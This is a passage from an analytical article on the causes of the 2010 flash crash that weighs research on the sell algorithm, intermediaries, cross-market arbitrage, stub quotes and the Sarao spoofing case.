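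A lower participation rate may not always mean a smaller crash. *The Anatomy of a Flash Crash, Modeled to the Millisecond* describes a more detailed simulation of the same afternoon, which found no steady relationship between the program's percentage of volume and the size of the fall. This doesn't contradict Paulin and colleagues, who measured how often crashes happened rather than how deep they were. One possible explanation is that a faster program finishes its order sooner, so it spends less time selling while the book is thin. The size of the fall also had no steady relationship with the limits on market makers' holdings. The fall was smaller when fundamental traders traded more often, as one would expect if the danger comes from a shortage of people willing to keep what they buy.

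Selling quickly can cause a large fall in price even without feedback from volume. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated a market in a single share priced at about $100. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. Selling 220,000 over five minutes lowered it by 9.2%, though the price recovered within minutes. The second order was only 1.8 times as large, but it sold 3.7 times as fast and lowered the price 3.5 times as much. Both orders had a fixed size and duration, so rising volume couldn't speed them up. If a fast enough sale can lower the price by 9% without the volume loop, the size of the 2010 crash isn't evidence that the loop was operating.

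Flash crashes can appear even in a simulated market with no large seller. In *Rock around the Clock*, Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues (2014) simulated a market of slow and fast traders. The slow ones trade at their own regular intervals, while the fast ones start trading when the price has moved by more than a certain amount. Over 50 runs of 1,200 simulated minutes each, the market averaged 8.8 flash crashes per run, defined as falls of at least 5% followed by a recovery within 30 minutes. When the researchers removed the fast traders, there were none. They traced the crashes to fast traders who widened the gap between buying and selling prices by using up the available orders, and who sometimes all sold at once.

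That rate is far too high to be realistic, since 1,200 minutes is only about three days of stock-market trading. The simulation still shows that traders who react quickly to price changes can produce a crash and a rebound among themselves, so the presence of a volume-following program on 6 May doesn't by itself establish that the crash needed one.

### Programs that mistake their own selling for news

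*Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (Bayraktar and Munk, 2017) shows mathematically that more sophisticated programs, which estimate their own price impact and adjust their speed accordingly, can have a feedback loop of their own.

In one model, several programs trade the same asset, each with a quantity to buy or sell by a deadline. Each program treats price movements as the combined result of its own trading, random noise, and a trend caused by everyone else. It estimates its own price impact, then estimates the trend from the remaining movement. Suppose a program is selling and its estimate of its own impact is too low. The price falls further than it predicted, and it attributes the difference to a downward trend. It then sells faster to avoid the lower prices it predicts, which pushes the price down further and makes the trend appear stronger.

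For programs with the same settings, Bayraktar and Munk derived an exact condition for this loop to get out of control:

u(na − b) × tanh(½T√(c/b)) ÷ √(bc) > 2

Here n is the number of programs that learn from the price, a is the true temporary impact of each program's trading, and b is the temporary impact each program assumes it has. Temporary impact is the part of the price change that lasts only while the trading continues. The programs' uncertainty about the trend is u, their aversion to the risk of holding an unfinished position is c, and the time they have is T. The tanh factor rises from 0 towards 1 as T increases.

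A crash therefore becomes possible when the programs underestimate their impact, when there are many of them, or when they revise their estimates of the trend very readily. A long deadline also increases the danger, while greater risk aversion reduces it. In this model, a crash means that the price heads towards infinity, up or down, before the deadline. No real price does that, so the result is best taken as a sign of instability, not as a prediction of how far a price would fall.

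Bayraktar and Munk worked through examples with two learning programs and a third that did not learn. In one example, the learning programs assumed a temporary impact of 0.75 when the true value was 1. The left side of the condition came to 1.11, and every program finished its order without trouble. In another, they assumed 0.2 when the true value was 0.5, and the researchers also lowered the programs' certainty about the trend and their risk aversion. The left side came to 4.33, and the price ran out of control about 27% of the way through the trading period. One learning program had started with a position to sell and the other with a position to buy, but as the crash approached, both traded in the same direction, faster and faster.

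The researchers chose these numbers to illustrate the mathematics, so they aren't evidence of how common such crashes are. The 2010 program couldn't have made this particular mistake, because it didn't take price into account. But the condition shows how far better estimates can help. If a single program estimates its own impact exactly, a and b are equal and n is 1, so the left side is zero and the loop can never run away. With two programs, the left side can still exceed 2 even if both estimates are perfect, because each program wrongly treats the other's trading as a market trend.

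## How did one futures sale disrupt hundreds of stocks?

The mutual fund group sold only E-minis, so its program never sent an order to a stock exchange. Other firms spread the disruption to stocks, and most of them used their own programs, with rules that made sense on an ordinary day.

### Intermediaries had little room for more contracts

Intermediaries limit how many contracts they hold while they look for a longer-term buyer, because each contract loses money when the price falls. To measure this limit, Kirilenko and colleagues counted an account as an intermediary if, over the three days before the crash, its end-of-day position averaged no more than 5% of its daily trading volume. Its holdings during the day also had to stay close to that closing position, typically within 0.5% of the day's volume. They classed the 16 busiest of these accounts as high-frequency traders and the others,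 about 189 on an average day, as market makers. Each market maker traded about one-thirtieth as often as a high-frequency trader.

The study kept these labels for 6 May regardless of how the accounts traded that day. Otherwise, any firm that bought heavily during the crash would have dropped out of the group, making the result circular.

The high-frequency traders and market makers together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. The high-frequency traders never held much more than 4,000, and the market makers never held much more than 1,500. The program had 75,000 contracts to sell, more than 12 times the two groups' combined maximum. That comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because other investors wanted to buy E-minis and keep them. But during the fall, fundamental sellers still sold 33,944 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought, which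 was more than five times the intermediaries' combined maximum.

Economic theory predicts their reluctance. Staying in the market all day costs money, so firms set aside only enough capital to handle the usual mismatches between buyers and sellers. When a much larger sale arrives, the price has to drop far enough to make the extra risk worth taking. Nobody in the E-mini market had a formal duty to keep buying.

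Kirilenko and colleagues also compared the intermediaries' holdings with the price, second by second. Market makers normally buy in the seconds when the price falls and sell when it rises, which steadies the market. High-frequency traders do the reverse over very short periods, because they are fast enough to trade against the last orders at a price just before it changes. On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders made 34% of all sales that traded immediately against waiting buy orders, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold this way before the best buying price dropped and 15% of the first 100 afterwards. In a summary for LSE Business Review, the researchers concluded that these firms are not simply electronic versions of traditional market makers.

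While the E-mini was falling on 6 May, market makers changed how they traded, but high-frequency traders hardly did. The high-frequency traders may still have contributed to the fall. Selling to the last buyers at a given price does little harm if new buy orders arrive a moment later, but far fewer were arriving that day. Shortly before the trading pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped sharply as they sold. The market makers kept the contracts they had bought until after the pause.

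The change in the market makers' behaviour is harder to interpret. Their trades became more closely linked to some price movements and less closely to others, and the changes roughly cancelled out. This suggests that the timing of their reactions changed, not that they stopped buying. Holdings and prices also affect each other, so the comparison can't show which was driving the other.

### Hot-potato trading

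The regulators' final report described the rapid re-trading among high-frequency traders as a hot-potato effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 p.m., high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of total trading volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

As a group, these firms stayed in the market. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, their share of E-mini trading fell from 34% on the previous three days to 29% on 6 May. But total volume more than doubled, so they traded at least two-thirds more contracts than usual.

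At its 9% rate, the selling program could have sold up to about 2,400 contracts in response to this burst of 27,000. The number may be lower, since the 27,000 may count trades between two high-frequency firms twice. The burst ended just one second before the pause, so most of the program's response would have come after trading resumed. Hot-potato trading in those seconds therefore explains little of the fall in price, but it may help explain why the program sold fastest during the rebound.

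### Arbitrage carried the selling into shares

The intermediaries could not absorb the gap of almost 34,000 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that most of it was bought by accounts they called opportunistic traders, which move in and out of positions during the day but hold larger amounts, and for longer, than intermediaries do. Their data covered only the E-mini, so they could not see what these accounts did in other markets, but they think many were doing cross-market arbitrage.

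Arbitrage would explain how the accounts could buy so much. A market maker that buys 1,000 E-minis loses money if the market falls. An arbitrageur that buys 1,000 E-minis and sells the same value of SPY is largely protected, because a gain on SPY offsets the loss on the futures. With the index at 1,100, the arbitrageur has to sell about $55 million of SPY, or roughly 500,000 shares. If arbitrageurs bought everything in the gap beyond the intermediaries' 6,000 contracts, they would have sold about $1.5 billion of SPY and individual shares in 13 minutes. The real figure was probably lower, because some opportunistic traders must have been doing something other than arbitrage.

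Prices in the two markets move together very quickly. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) compares price changes in the E-mini, which traded on computers in Chicago, with orders for SPY on Nasdaq's computers in New Jersey. On 6 May, SPY orders began to shift 7 to 8 milliseconds after the E-mini price changed. Light takes nearly 4 milliseconds to travel that far, which left too little time for a person to react, so programs must have been making these adjustments. Some were presumably for arbitrage, and others would have come from traders who treated the E-mini's fall as news.

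This coupling between the two markets is normal. *Cross-Asset Market Order Flow, Liquidity, and Price Discovery*, a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, found that buying and selling in the E-mini and in S&P 500 funds tend to move together for short periods. It also found that trading across the two markets matters most to liquidity when prices are volatile. The connection usually helps somebody selling a large futures position, because it gives them indirect access to buyers in the stock market.

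### Did the links do the damage, or their failure?

In Chilton's explanation, the links between markets were the problem because arbitrageurs spread the disruption through them. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argue almost the opposite in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. They contend that arbitrage broke down, which left the fund group dependent on buyers in the futures market alone.

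Using the seller's own trading data and order-book records, they estimated that the breakdown began at about 2:44:27 p.m., a minute before the pause, and lasted until about 2:53:33. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen wrote that E-minis were at one point offered at more than 1% below the bid for SPY. An arbitrageur could have made about $540 on each contract, but the gap did not close.

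Yueshen estimated the seller's excess cost at $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of the sale. The average cost was about 0.07% for the ordinary share orders that Beason and Wahal studied. Yueshen's upper estimate looks too high if it measures the cost against the price when the sale began. It equals about 61 index points per contract, but the E-mini was never more than 72 points below its starting price and was much closer to it for most of the sale.

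The price gap between the markets can explain only part of even the lower estimate. If all of the roughly 40,000 E-mini contracts that the program sold after the pause had been priced 1% too low, the seller would have lost about $22 million. Most of the cost must therefore have come from the fall in both markets. The breakdown could explain this part too only if it made the fall much worse by preventing buyers in the stock market from supporting the E-mini.

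Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence for this suggestive. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares in which arbitrage between exchanges failed first were also the first to crash, which supports the theory. But the same pattern would appear if fear of a crash in a particular share drove arbitrageurs away from it. The breakdown could have deepened the E-mini's plunge but could not have started it, because the plunge began at about 2:41, more than three minutes before the estimated time of the breakdown.

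Aldrich and colleagues found that the link between SPY and the E-mini broke later. SPY orders on Nasdaq kept responding to the E-mini until the pause at 2:45:28, stopped responding when trading resumed, and did not start again until about 2:55. The two prices were furthest apart shortly after 2:46:30, and for about three minutes traders regularly paid several index points more for SPY than for the E-mini.

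The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. A trader who sees the E-mini fall can lower a bid for SPY without buying any E-minis. If many traders did this in the last minute before the pause, the fall in futures was still pulling down share prices while enough buyers were no longer coming from the stock market to the futures market. Such a partial failure of the link between the two markets could be worse than a working link or no link at all. Neither study shows that this happened, but it fits the findings of both.

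Aldrich and colleagues suggest that firms passed up an apparently easy $540 because they had reached their risk limits. The companies that settle and guarantee trades limit how large a position each trading firm can have. An arbitrageur that bought E-minis and sold SPY throughout the fall would have built up a large position on each side. The two positions largely offset each other, but the firm still needed enough collateral for both. Normally a firm can reverse its trades as prices go up and down, but on 6 May prices moved in one direction for several minutes, so positions kept growing. New firms with room for the trade would then have needed a few minutes to enter the market, about as long as the price gap lasted.

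This remains a conjecture because the researchers couldn't see individual firms' limits. They also considered whether heavy message traffic had overloaded the connections between exchanges. E-mini traffic that afternoon was not dramatically different from traffic on 9 August 2011, another turbulent day, when SPY orders did respond to the E-mini. This is some evidence against an overload, but faster connections between Chicago and New Jersey had opened between the two dates.

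Arbitrage that worked probably spread the fall to shares while reducing it in the E-mini. The failure of arbitrage probably worsened the fund group's losses. Neither effect explains the most extreme share prices, because many trades at those prices took place when the E-mini was already recovering.

### How shares traded at one cent and at $100,000

Shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m., at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Somebody also bought Apple shares for almost $100,000 each. Aldrich and colleagues cite both examples. The Apple trade is especially informative because a wave of selling can't push a price up. In both cases, nearly all the realistic orders on one side of the order book had gone.

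According to the regulators' final report, many offers to buy and sell shares disappeared on 6 May because firms' trading systems had paused automatically. Firms that regularly make these offers program their systems to stop after an unusually large price move. A fall of 10% in a few minutes without any news may be a data error, and a program that keeps trading on false prices can lose a lot of money before anybody notices. Stopping to check is a sensible precaution for each firm, but the market-wide fall triggered many of these pauses at about the same time.

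Once their systems had stopped, the firms had to decide whether to restart them. They worried about the accuracy of the data, their losses and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Suppose a firm bought a share for half its earlier price and quickly sold it for a little more. If the exchange cancelled the purchase but let the sale stand, the firm would have sold a share it didn't own and might have to buy a replacement at the full price. Cancelling trades at absurd prices protects investors, but it also made it riskier to buy shares as they fell, which could have kept prices from becoming absurd. Some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely.

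Traders also had reason to doubt the data. Aldrich and colleagues found that some reports of SPY trades reached the public data feed later and later, starting at about the time the crash began. Anyone relying on that feed would have seen out-of-date prices mixed with current ones. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. The researchers call this work preliminary and say the delay may have been a symptom of the rapid trading. The labels also appeared shortly after the E-mini's five-second pause, so we can't tell from the timing alone which of the two brought traders back.

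Brokers usually pass small investors' orders to large dealers, which fill many of them by trading with the customers directly. That afternoon, many dealers sent the orders on to the public exchanges instead. This protected the dealers from the large losses they could quickly accumulate by buying from every worried customer in a falling market, but it added sell orders to the exchanges when they had unusually few buyers.

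Many of those orders were stop-losses. An ordinary stop-loss becomes a market order once the share falls to a chosen price, so that price triggers the sale but doesn't set a minimum. In a normal market, the share sells for close to the chosen price, but if most buyers have withdrawn, it sells at the best remaining bid, however low.

For some shares, the best remaining bid was one cent. Exchanges required their registered market makers to display both a buying and a selling price throughout the day, but the rules, which regulators later tightened, let them set prices far from the market. A firm that did not want to trade could therefore offer to buy at $0.01 and sell at $100,000. Traders call these placeholder prices stub quotes. Nobody expected them to be filled, because other orders nearly always offered better prices.

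In an invented example, a share has been trading at about $10, but its real buy orders have shrunk to 200 shares at $9.95. The only other bid is a stub quote at one cent. An investor's stop-loss order then triggers a market sale of 500 shares. The first 200 sell for $1,990 and the other 300 for a total of $3, so the investor receives $1,993 instead of the expected sum of nearly $5,000. Similarly, a buyer can end up paying a stub quote of $100,000 a share when the real sell orders have gone.

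Stub quotes are the hardest of these practices to defend, since they met a market maker's formal duty without providing a useful price. The other practices had ordinary purposes, and each worked well enough as long as most other firms carried on as usual. One firm can safely pause if its competitors are still quoting prices. A stop-loss order limits an investor's loss if there are buyers near the chosen price, and a dealer that sends its customers' orders to an exchange does them little harm if the exchange has buyers. On 6 May all these conditions failed within a few minutes, partly because of the practices themselves.

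Exchange-traded funds accounted for a disproportionate share of the cancelled trades, perhaps partly because market makers value a fund from the prices of the shares it owns and could no longer trust those prices. The division of trading among exchanges also seems to have contributed. By 2010, investors could trade the same US share or fund in many places, each with its own order book. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, found that measures of this fragmentation help explain which securities had extreme price movements. The funds that traded at stub-quote prices had relatively fragmented trading. When buyers are spread over many order books and some of them leave, a smaller sale can use up the real orders in any one book and reach the stub quote underneath.

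## Was the sell algorithm really the cause?

People who blame the program for the crash can mean different things. The strongest claim is that the sale was a sufficient cause, meaning it would have brought the market down whatever other traders were doing. A weaker claim is that it was a necessary, or "but-for", cause, meaning the crash would not have happened without it. The weakest is that it was a trigger, the event that set off a crash in a market already prone to one. A trigger need not be necessary, because in a fragile enough market another shock might have set off a crash an hour later.

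The sale was not enough by itself to cause the crash. The same firm had sold at least as many contracts in one day within the previous year without a crash, and on 6 May the program sold more than half its order while the price was rising. The regulators didn't claim that the sale alone was enough. Their final report described it as taking place in a volatile market with thinning liquidity, and Kirilenko and colleagues read the report as naming the sale as a triggering event. The dispute is over whether the sale was the trigger, and whether the crash would have happened without it.

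### The size of the order

Waddell & Reed argued that its trades were too small to matter. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the firm said its managers had decided to reduce their exposure to shares quickly because they saw a growing risk that Europe's debt crisis would reach the US. It put its sale at 1% of the day's E-mini volume and called the contract highly liquid. It also believed it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis during the sell-off. In a letter to its financial advisers, quoted by Cummings (2010) in *Waddell Stupidity Caused Crash*, the firm said there was no evidence that its trades had disrupted the market.

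The futures exchange largely agreed. CME Group (2010) described the orders as legitimate hedging by a manager with a $75 billion portfolio, and calculated that they made up 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day. It pointed out that the program sent small orders and that other traders didn't know the total. More tellingly, it reported that the program accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest. CME Group had its own reputation to protect, since the regulators had just traced the crash to its market, but it also had the complete trading records.

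The 1.3% figure is a weak defence. It compares about 19 minutes of selling with a whole day of trading, and someone selling at 2:40 p.m. can't sell to the people who were buying at 10 a.m. The day's volume also includes contracts that intermediaries passed among themselves. A better comparison is with the shortage of lasting buyers. During the fall, fundamental sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought, and the program sold about 35,000, roughly the size of the entire shortage. Without the program's sales, the shortage would disappear if everyone else's trades stayed the same. They would not have, because some people bought only because the price had dropped and others sold for the same reason.

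How far should a sale of this size move the price? Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, compared several answers with the 5.12% fall they used for the flash crash. What they call the conventional view, that selling 1% of a market's total value lowers its price by about 1%, predicts a fall of only 0.03%. The square-root rule gives a larger figure. The sale was about 1.49% of average daily volume, so if the price typically moves 2% in a day, the rule predicts:

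2% × √0.0149 ≈ 0.24%

Their own theory predicts 0.61%. It measures time by how often traders place separate bets, rather than by the clock. By this measure, one day in the index futures market equals about 225 days in the market for a typical stock. Selling 1.49% of a day's volume in index futures is then like selling 1.49% of a stock's daily volume every day for 225 days, a total of about 335% of one day's volume.

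Even this prediction accounts for only about an eighth of the fall, and it is based on the whole order, although the program sold more than half of it after the low. Something else must have multiplied the effect, and Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest it was the speed of the sale. Their formula leaves out both speed and the fragility of the market. Their other cases fit this idea fairly well. In October 1987, sales that the press attributed to the investor George Soros were also very fast, and the price fell 22% when the theory predicted about 6%. In 1929, when sellers spread forced sales over several weeks, the market fell 25% instead of the predicted 46%.

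But Kyle and Obizhaeva studied only five crashes, which they chose because the size of the selling had become public. Their sample includes no large, fast sales that weren't followed by a crash, so it can't be used to estimate how often selling quickly leads to one. Kyle also co-wrote the E-mini study that the regulators drew on, so this is not an independent assessment of the official account.

### Limit orders or market orders?

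The most persistent critic of the official account was Nanex, a company that sells market data. According to ai-CIO, a magazine for institutional investors, Waddell & Reed gave Nanex the records of the sale, and Barclays certified that they were authentic. A second ai-CIO article, *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade*, reported that the algorithm belonged to Barclays Capital, the broker, rather than to Waddell & Reed. Both companies therefore had reasons to want the program cleared. The records may still be accurate, but those interests are a reason to look for other evidence.

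The first of Nanex's two main claims, that most of the selling came after the low, agrees with the regulators' figures. So the selling that could have contributed to the fall was worth $1.9 billion, not the $4.1 billion that most accounts cite.

The second claim was that the program never took liquidity. In an April 2012 text, which the forum user kbit reposted as *Nanex ~ The SEC Redefines Liquidity (when it's convenient)*, Nanex wrote that the program always placed its sell orders above the best bid, the highest price any buyer was offering, and waited. If the best bid was 1,110.00, for example, it might offer contracts at 1,110.25 and sell only if somebody paid that price. A seller like this can't use up the buy orders in the book. Nanex added that if no more buyers had come, the program would have ended the day with contracts left to sell.

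Nanex questioned one of Kirilenko's co-authors about an early version of their study, which described high-frequency traders as providing liquidity to the sell program and later competing with it for liquidity. The co-author replied that a firm can provide liquidity by buying at the seller's price, because it takes on contracts the seller wants to get rid of. Nanex called this definition bizarre. By the exchange's definition, which the study used elsewhere, the waiting order provides liquidity and the order that trades against it takes liquidity. The co-author conceded that the wording was confusing, but had a point about the economics, because after such a trade the fund has reduced its risk and the high-frequency trader holds contracts it will soon want to sell.

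A program that uses only limit orders can therefore still push the price down. Its offers absorb buying that might otherwise have raised the price, and they fill the inventories of intermediaries, who then sell to the remaining buyers. Consistent with this, Beason and Wahal found that orders for shares move quoted prices even when they only join the queue.

Nanex's description may be wrong. Menkveld and Yueshen, who also worked from the seller's trading data, found that half of the sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders, as Kirilenko and colleagues report, so the program did sometimes sell directly to waiting buyers. Their finding deserves more weight than Nanex's description, partly because it went through academic review and partly because Menkveld declared no competing financial interests. But the market orders may not have accounted for half of the contracts sold, so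 we still don't know how much of the sale used up buy orders.

### Did the program ignore the price?

Eric Scott Hunsader, the founder of Nanex, also disputed the regulators' statement that the program sold without regard to price, saying in The TRADE's *Mixed signals on 6 May* (2010) that it definitely took price into account. Menkveld's early draft partly supports him. According to its conclusion, quoted in Themis Trading's *Who Really Did Cause The Flash Crash?* (2013), the seller aimed for a share of volume but did not follow the target blindly, and timed trades to benefit from brief price rises.

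These accounts can be reconciled. A program can choose a good moment within each minute to sell its next few contracts and still have no price below which it stops selling. It would then respond to a move of a quarter of a point but not to a fall of 60 points. The regulators' description is accurate about the program's response to large falls, which matters more in a crash, but misleading about its response to small moves.

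Cummings, who owned the high-frequency trading firm Tradebot, argued that the algorithm had done exactly what its designers intended, and that the mistake was the trader's, who could easily have set a price limit but did not. Cummings had an obvious interest in this answer, because high-frequency firms were the other main suspects. *Mixed signals on 6 May* asked why nobody stepped in. Both the fund and its broker would normally have had staff watching such an order.

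### What share of volume did it reach?

The regulators' figures are hard to reconcile with a program that kept to its 9% target. According to their final report, high-frequency firms traded nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., or over 33% of total volume. Total volume in those three minutes would then have been about 420,000 contracts, and a program keeping to 9% would have sold about 38,000 of them. But the program sold only about 35,000 contracts in the whole 13-minute fall.

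The program may have fallen short of its 9% target. Even if it had sold all 35,000 contracts in those three minutes, its share would have been only 8.3%, and it was probably lower because the program had been selling since 2:32. Alternatively, the 420,000 figure may include every contract twice, once for the buyer and once for the seller, which can easily happen when analysts add up the trading of individual accounts. True volume would then be about 210,000 contracts, and 9% of that would be about 19,000, well below the 35,000 the program sold in total.

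According to CME Group, the program accounted for less than 5% of volume during the plunge, well below its 9% target. It could still have been following its rule, which was to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume. If trading doubled from one minute to the next, that would be only 4.5% of the current minute's volume. Limit orders could also have reduced its share, because few buyers will pay more than the best bid while the price is collapsing.

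Themis Trading, a brokerage firm, put the program's share of trading volume over its whole run at 9%, based on a total of about 833,000 contracts. Dividing the program's 75,000 contracts by 0.09 gives the same total, so the 9% may be the program's target rather than a measured share. CME Group put the share at less than 9%.

This weakens any account in which the program sold faster and faster as volume rose during the plunge. The program could still have been important, because 5% of volume can be a large part of the net selling. On the lower estimate of volume, about 70,000 contracts a minute, a 5% share means the program sold roughly 12,000 contracts in three and a half minutes. High-frequency firms traded far more, but they bought nearly as much as they sold, and reduced their holdings by only about 2,000 contracts.

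The same estimate implies that the program sold at least 23,000 contracts before the fastest part of the fall. If those sales caused the crash, much of their effect was probably delayed and came from using up intermediaries' and arbitrageurs' willingness to hold more contracts.

Menkveld's draft also found a much shorter delay. The program's trades did not directly cause any of the steep falls before the pause, but about 300 milliseconds after those trades, other traders sold heavily and the price dropped sharply. Other programs reacting to the sale would produce roughly this pattern, though the timing could also be partly a coincidence. If the program sold during brief price rises, as the draft also found, some of the falls that followed may have been those rises ending. The draft attributed the crash to interaction among traders, not to any single trader.

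### Why the price rose while the program kept selling

The program sold fastest during the rebound, and Nanex took this as strong evidence in the program's favour.

Part of the answer is that the price depends on everyone's orders. When buyers returned after the five-second pause, the contracts were 6% cheaper than at 2:32 and cheaper than the equivalent shares. Buyers wanted more contracts than the program and the remaining sellers were offering.

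Price changes may also have driven the algorithm's selling, rather than the other way around. A program that uses many limit orders sells slowly when buyers are scarce and quickly when they are eager, which would explain the fast selling as the price rose. The volume rule would have added to this effect, because the first minutes after the pause followed some of the heaviest trading of the day.

The rebound shows that selling 7,000 contracts a minute won't crash the market when enough people want to buy, and that the state of the order book mattered more than the program's speed. But the program probably still affected prices by slowing the recovery. Yueshen's article in INSEAD Knowledge notes that E-mini prices recovered more slowly than SPY prices while the seller was selling most of its contracts.

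### Was the market already breaking down?

If buyers were leaving before 2:32 p.m., the program may have been less important than it seems. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) tried to measure this with VPIN, an estimate of how one-sided trading is. VPIN divides trading into blocks of equal volume and estimates how much of each block came from hurried buyers and how much from hurried sellers. If hurried sellers account for 7,000 contracts in a block of 10,000 and hurried buyers for 3,000, the imbalance is 4,000 contracts, or 40%. VPIN is the average of this percentage over the most recent blocks.

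One-sided trading is dangerous for market makers because it often means the people trading with them know something the market makers don't. Easley and his colleagues, who call such trading toxic, found abnormal levels of it in the hours before the crash and argued that it drove market makers away.

VPIN is controversial. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found that it peaked after the crash, not before, and that its apparent ability to predict turbulence came mainly from its connection with trading volume. VPIN also uses price changes over short intervals to estimate whether buyers or sellers initiated trades, so trading on a volatile afternoon can look one-sided even when it isn't. Easley and his colleagues rejected these criticisms in a published reply.

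Even without VPIN, we know the market was weak, since more than half of the waiting buy orders in the E-mini had disappeared by 2:30. But that weakness doesn't rule out the program as a cause. If anything, it explains how a sale that should have moved the price by less than 1% could have contributed to a fall of over 5%.

Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* reports that Nanex proposed a different trigger, a sale of $125 million of E-minis at 2:42 p.m. followed 25 microseconds later by a sale of more than $100 million of exchange-traded funds. Light takes nearly 4,000 microseconds to travel between the two markets, so the second sale could not have been a reaction to the first. Either somebody planned both sales, as Nanex suspected, or the reported interval is wrong.

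The futures part of this sale was about 2,250 contracts, close to what the program sold in an average minute of the fall. Selling that many at once could well have hurt a thin market. However, the plunge had already started at about 2:41, after the program had been selling for nine minutes, so the sale Nanex proposed as the cause can explain an acceleration of the plunge better than its start.

Hunsader also complained that the regulators had treated high-frequency firms' rapid selling as normal. In a 2014 version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues came closer to his view than the official report had. They concluded that these firms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by reaching the available buyers before everyone else.

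### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. The regulators' 2010 report had not mentioned him. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, but the plea did not establish how his orders affected the price on 6 May. A judge in Chicago sentenced him in January 2020 to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement.

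According to the criminal complaint, Sarao's program typically placed sell orders for 600 contracts at each of four price levels, starting three steps above the best selling price, for a total of 2,400 contracts. It moved the orders with the market so that they wouldn't trade. On 6 May, according to the complaint, this activity ended at about 2:40 p.m., just before the plunge.

Many commentators doubted that one man could have had such an effect. IHS Markit's *A looter, yes. But the cause of the Flash Crash...Noooo* compared him to someone who steals during a blackout, and contrasted his alleged $170–200 million of sell orders with the fund group's $4.1 billion. That comparison is not quite fair to the prosecutors, because a fake order is meant to work by being seen, not by trading. More oddly, the exchange said that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause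 the crash, although the regulators' report had placed the trigger there (CME Group, 2015).

Aldrich and colleagues tested the accusation against Sarao with the E-mini order book, recorded to the millisecond at all ten public price levels. They found an unusual excess of sell orders in the half hour before the crash at the deeper levels, where Sarao was active, while the first four levels looked fairly balanced. But several days in late April and early May had similar excesses and no crash.

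They then took 34 trading days between April 2010 and August 2011 and estimated how waiting orders affect the price over the next five seconds:

price change = β₀ + β₁ × (contracts offered for sale − contracts wanted by buyers) + error

At the levels Sarao used, an extra 2,400 contracts for sale was associated with a price change of −0.0135 basis points. On 6 May that would have been less than a hundredth of the smallest price step the exchange allows. The E-mini lost about 500 basis points in the plunge, about 37,000 times as much. Even this effect was statistically significant only when the sample included 6 May. The researchers point out that the same pattern would appear if Sarao had been active on a day when the market fell for other reasons. A second model, which followed the effect for about two minutes and allowed for feedback between orders and prices, also found almost no effect.

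This is strong evidence against a direct, short-term effect on an ordinary day, but weaker evidence against an effect on an unusual one. Two hours of visible selling pressure might slowly discourage buyers in a way that neither model would detect, and an average over 34 days could obscure a large effect in a market close to collapse. Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can now disprove that other programs were monitoring imbalances deep in the order book and withdrew because of them. They still think Sarao's trading was probably not a but-for cause, and that even if it was, nobody could have foreseen the result.

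Even if Sarao's orders contributed to the crash, the sell program could also have been necessary. A crash may require both a thin market and a large sale, so evidence that one contributed doesn't rule out the other.

### A simulated crash with and without the seller

Aldrich and colleagues concluded that the official explanation, an unsettled market combined with a large and badly executed sale, was consistent with their data. To show how it could work, they simulated a market with two high-frequency traders and one agent, representing everyone else, that places and fills orders at random. The high-frequency traders do the same until the price has moved two steps in one direction. If it has fallen, they buy nothing, sell to everyone at the best bid, then offer to trade again one step lower.

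The researchers ran each setting 100 times, and each run simulated about 17 minutes of trading. They counted a crash when the price moved by more than 5% within about a minute. To represent the fund group's program, they raised the chance that the ordinary agent's next trade or quote would be on the selling side from 50% to 54%.

| Turns taken by the ordinary agent | Crashes in 100 runs, no large seller | Crashes in 100 runs, large seller |
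|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 70% | 11 | 22 |
| 50% | 53 | 68 |
| 20% | 72 | 85 |
| 5% | 87 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100 |

In this market, the seller is neither necessary nor sufficient for a crash. Crashes are rare when ordinary traders are active, even with the seller, and almost certain when most of them have left, even without it. Between these extremes, the seller makes a crash more likely.

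The seller had a much larger effect than the table suggests. The middle rows make it look as though most of the crashes would have happened anyway, but they count sudden rises as well as falls. Without a seller, the simulated market has no tendency in either direction, so about half of the 53 crashes in the 50% row should be rises. The seller therefore increased the number of falls from about 26 to between 34 and 68, and probably to the upper part of that range.

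The simulation can't show which row describes 6 May, and its high-frequency traders follow a rule that produces runaway prices almost by design. Aldrich and colleagues call it a stylized model and accept that other models could produce similar crashes. The simulation shows that the official account is coherent, which some critics had doubted, but not that it is true.

Delayed reports of SPY trades may also have helped cause the crash. The delays affected off-exchange trades, which made up about 18% of SPY volume on 6 May. Reported SPY prices differed by more than 50 cents within 878 quarter-second intervals that day, but within no more than one on any of the other 33 days studied.

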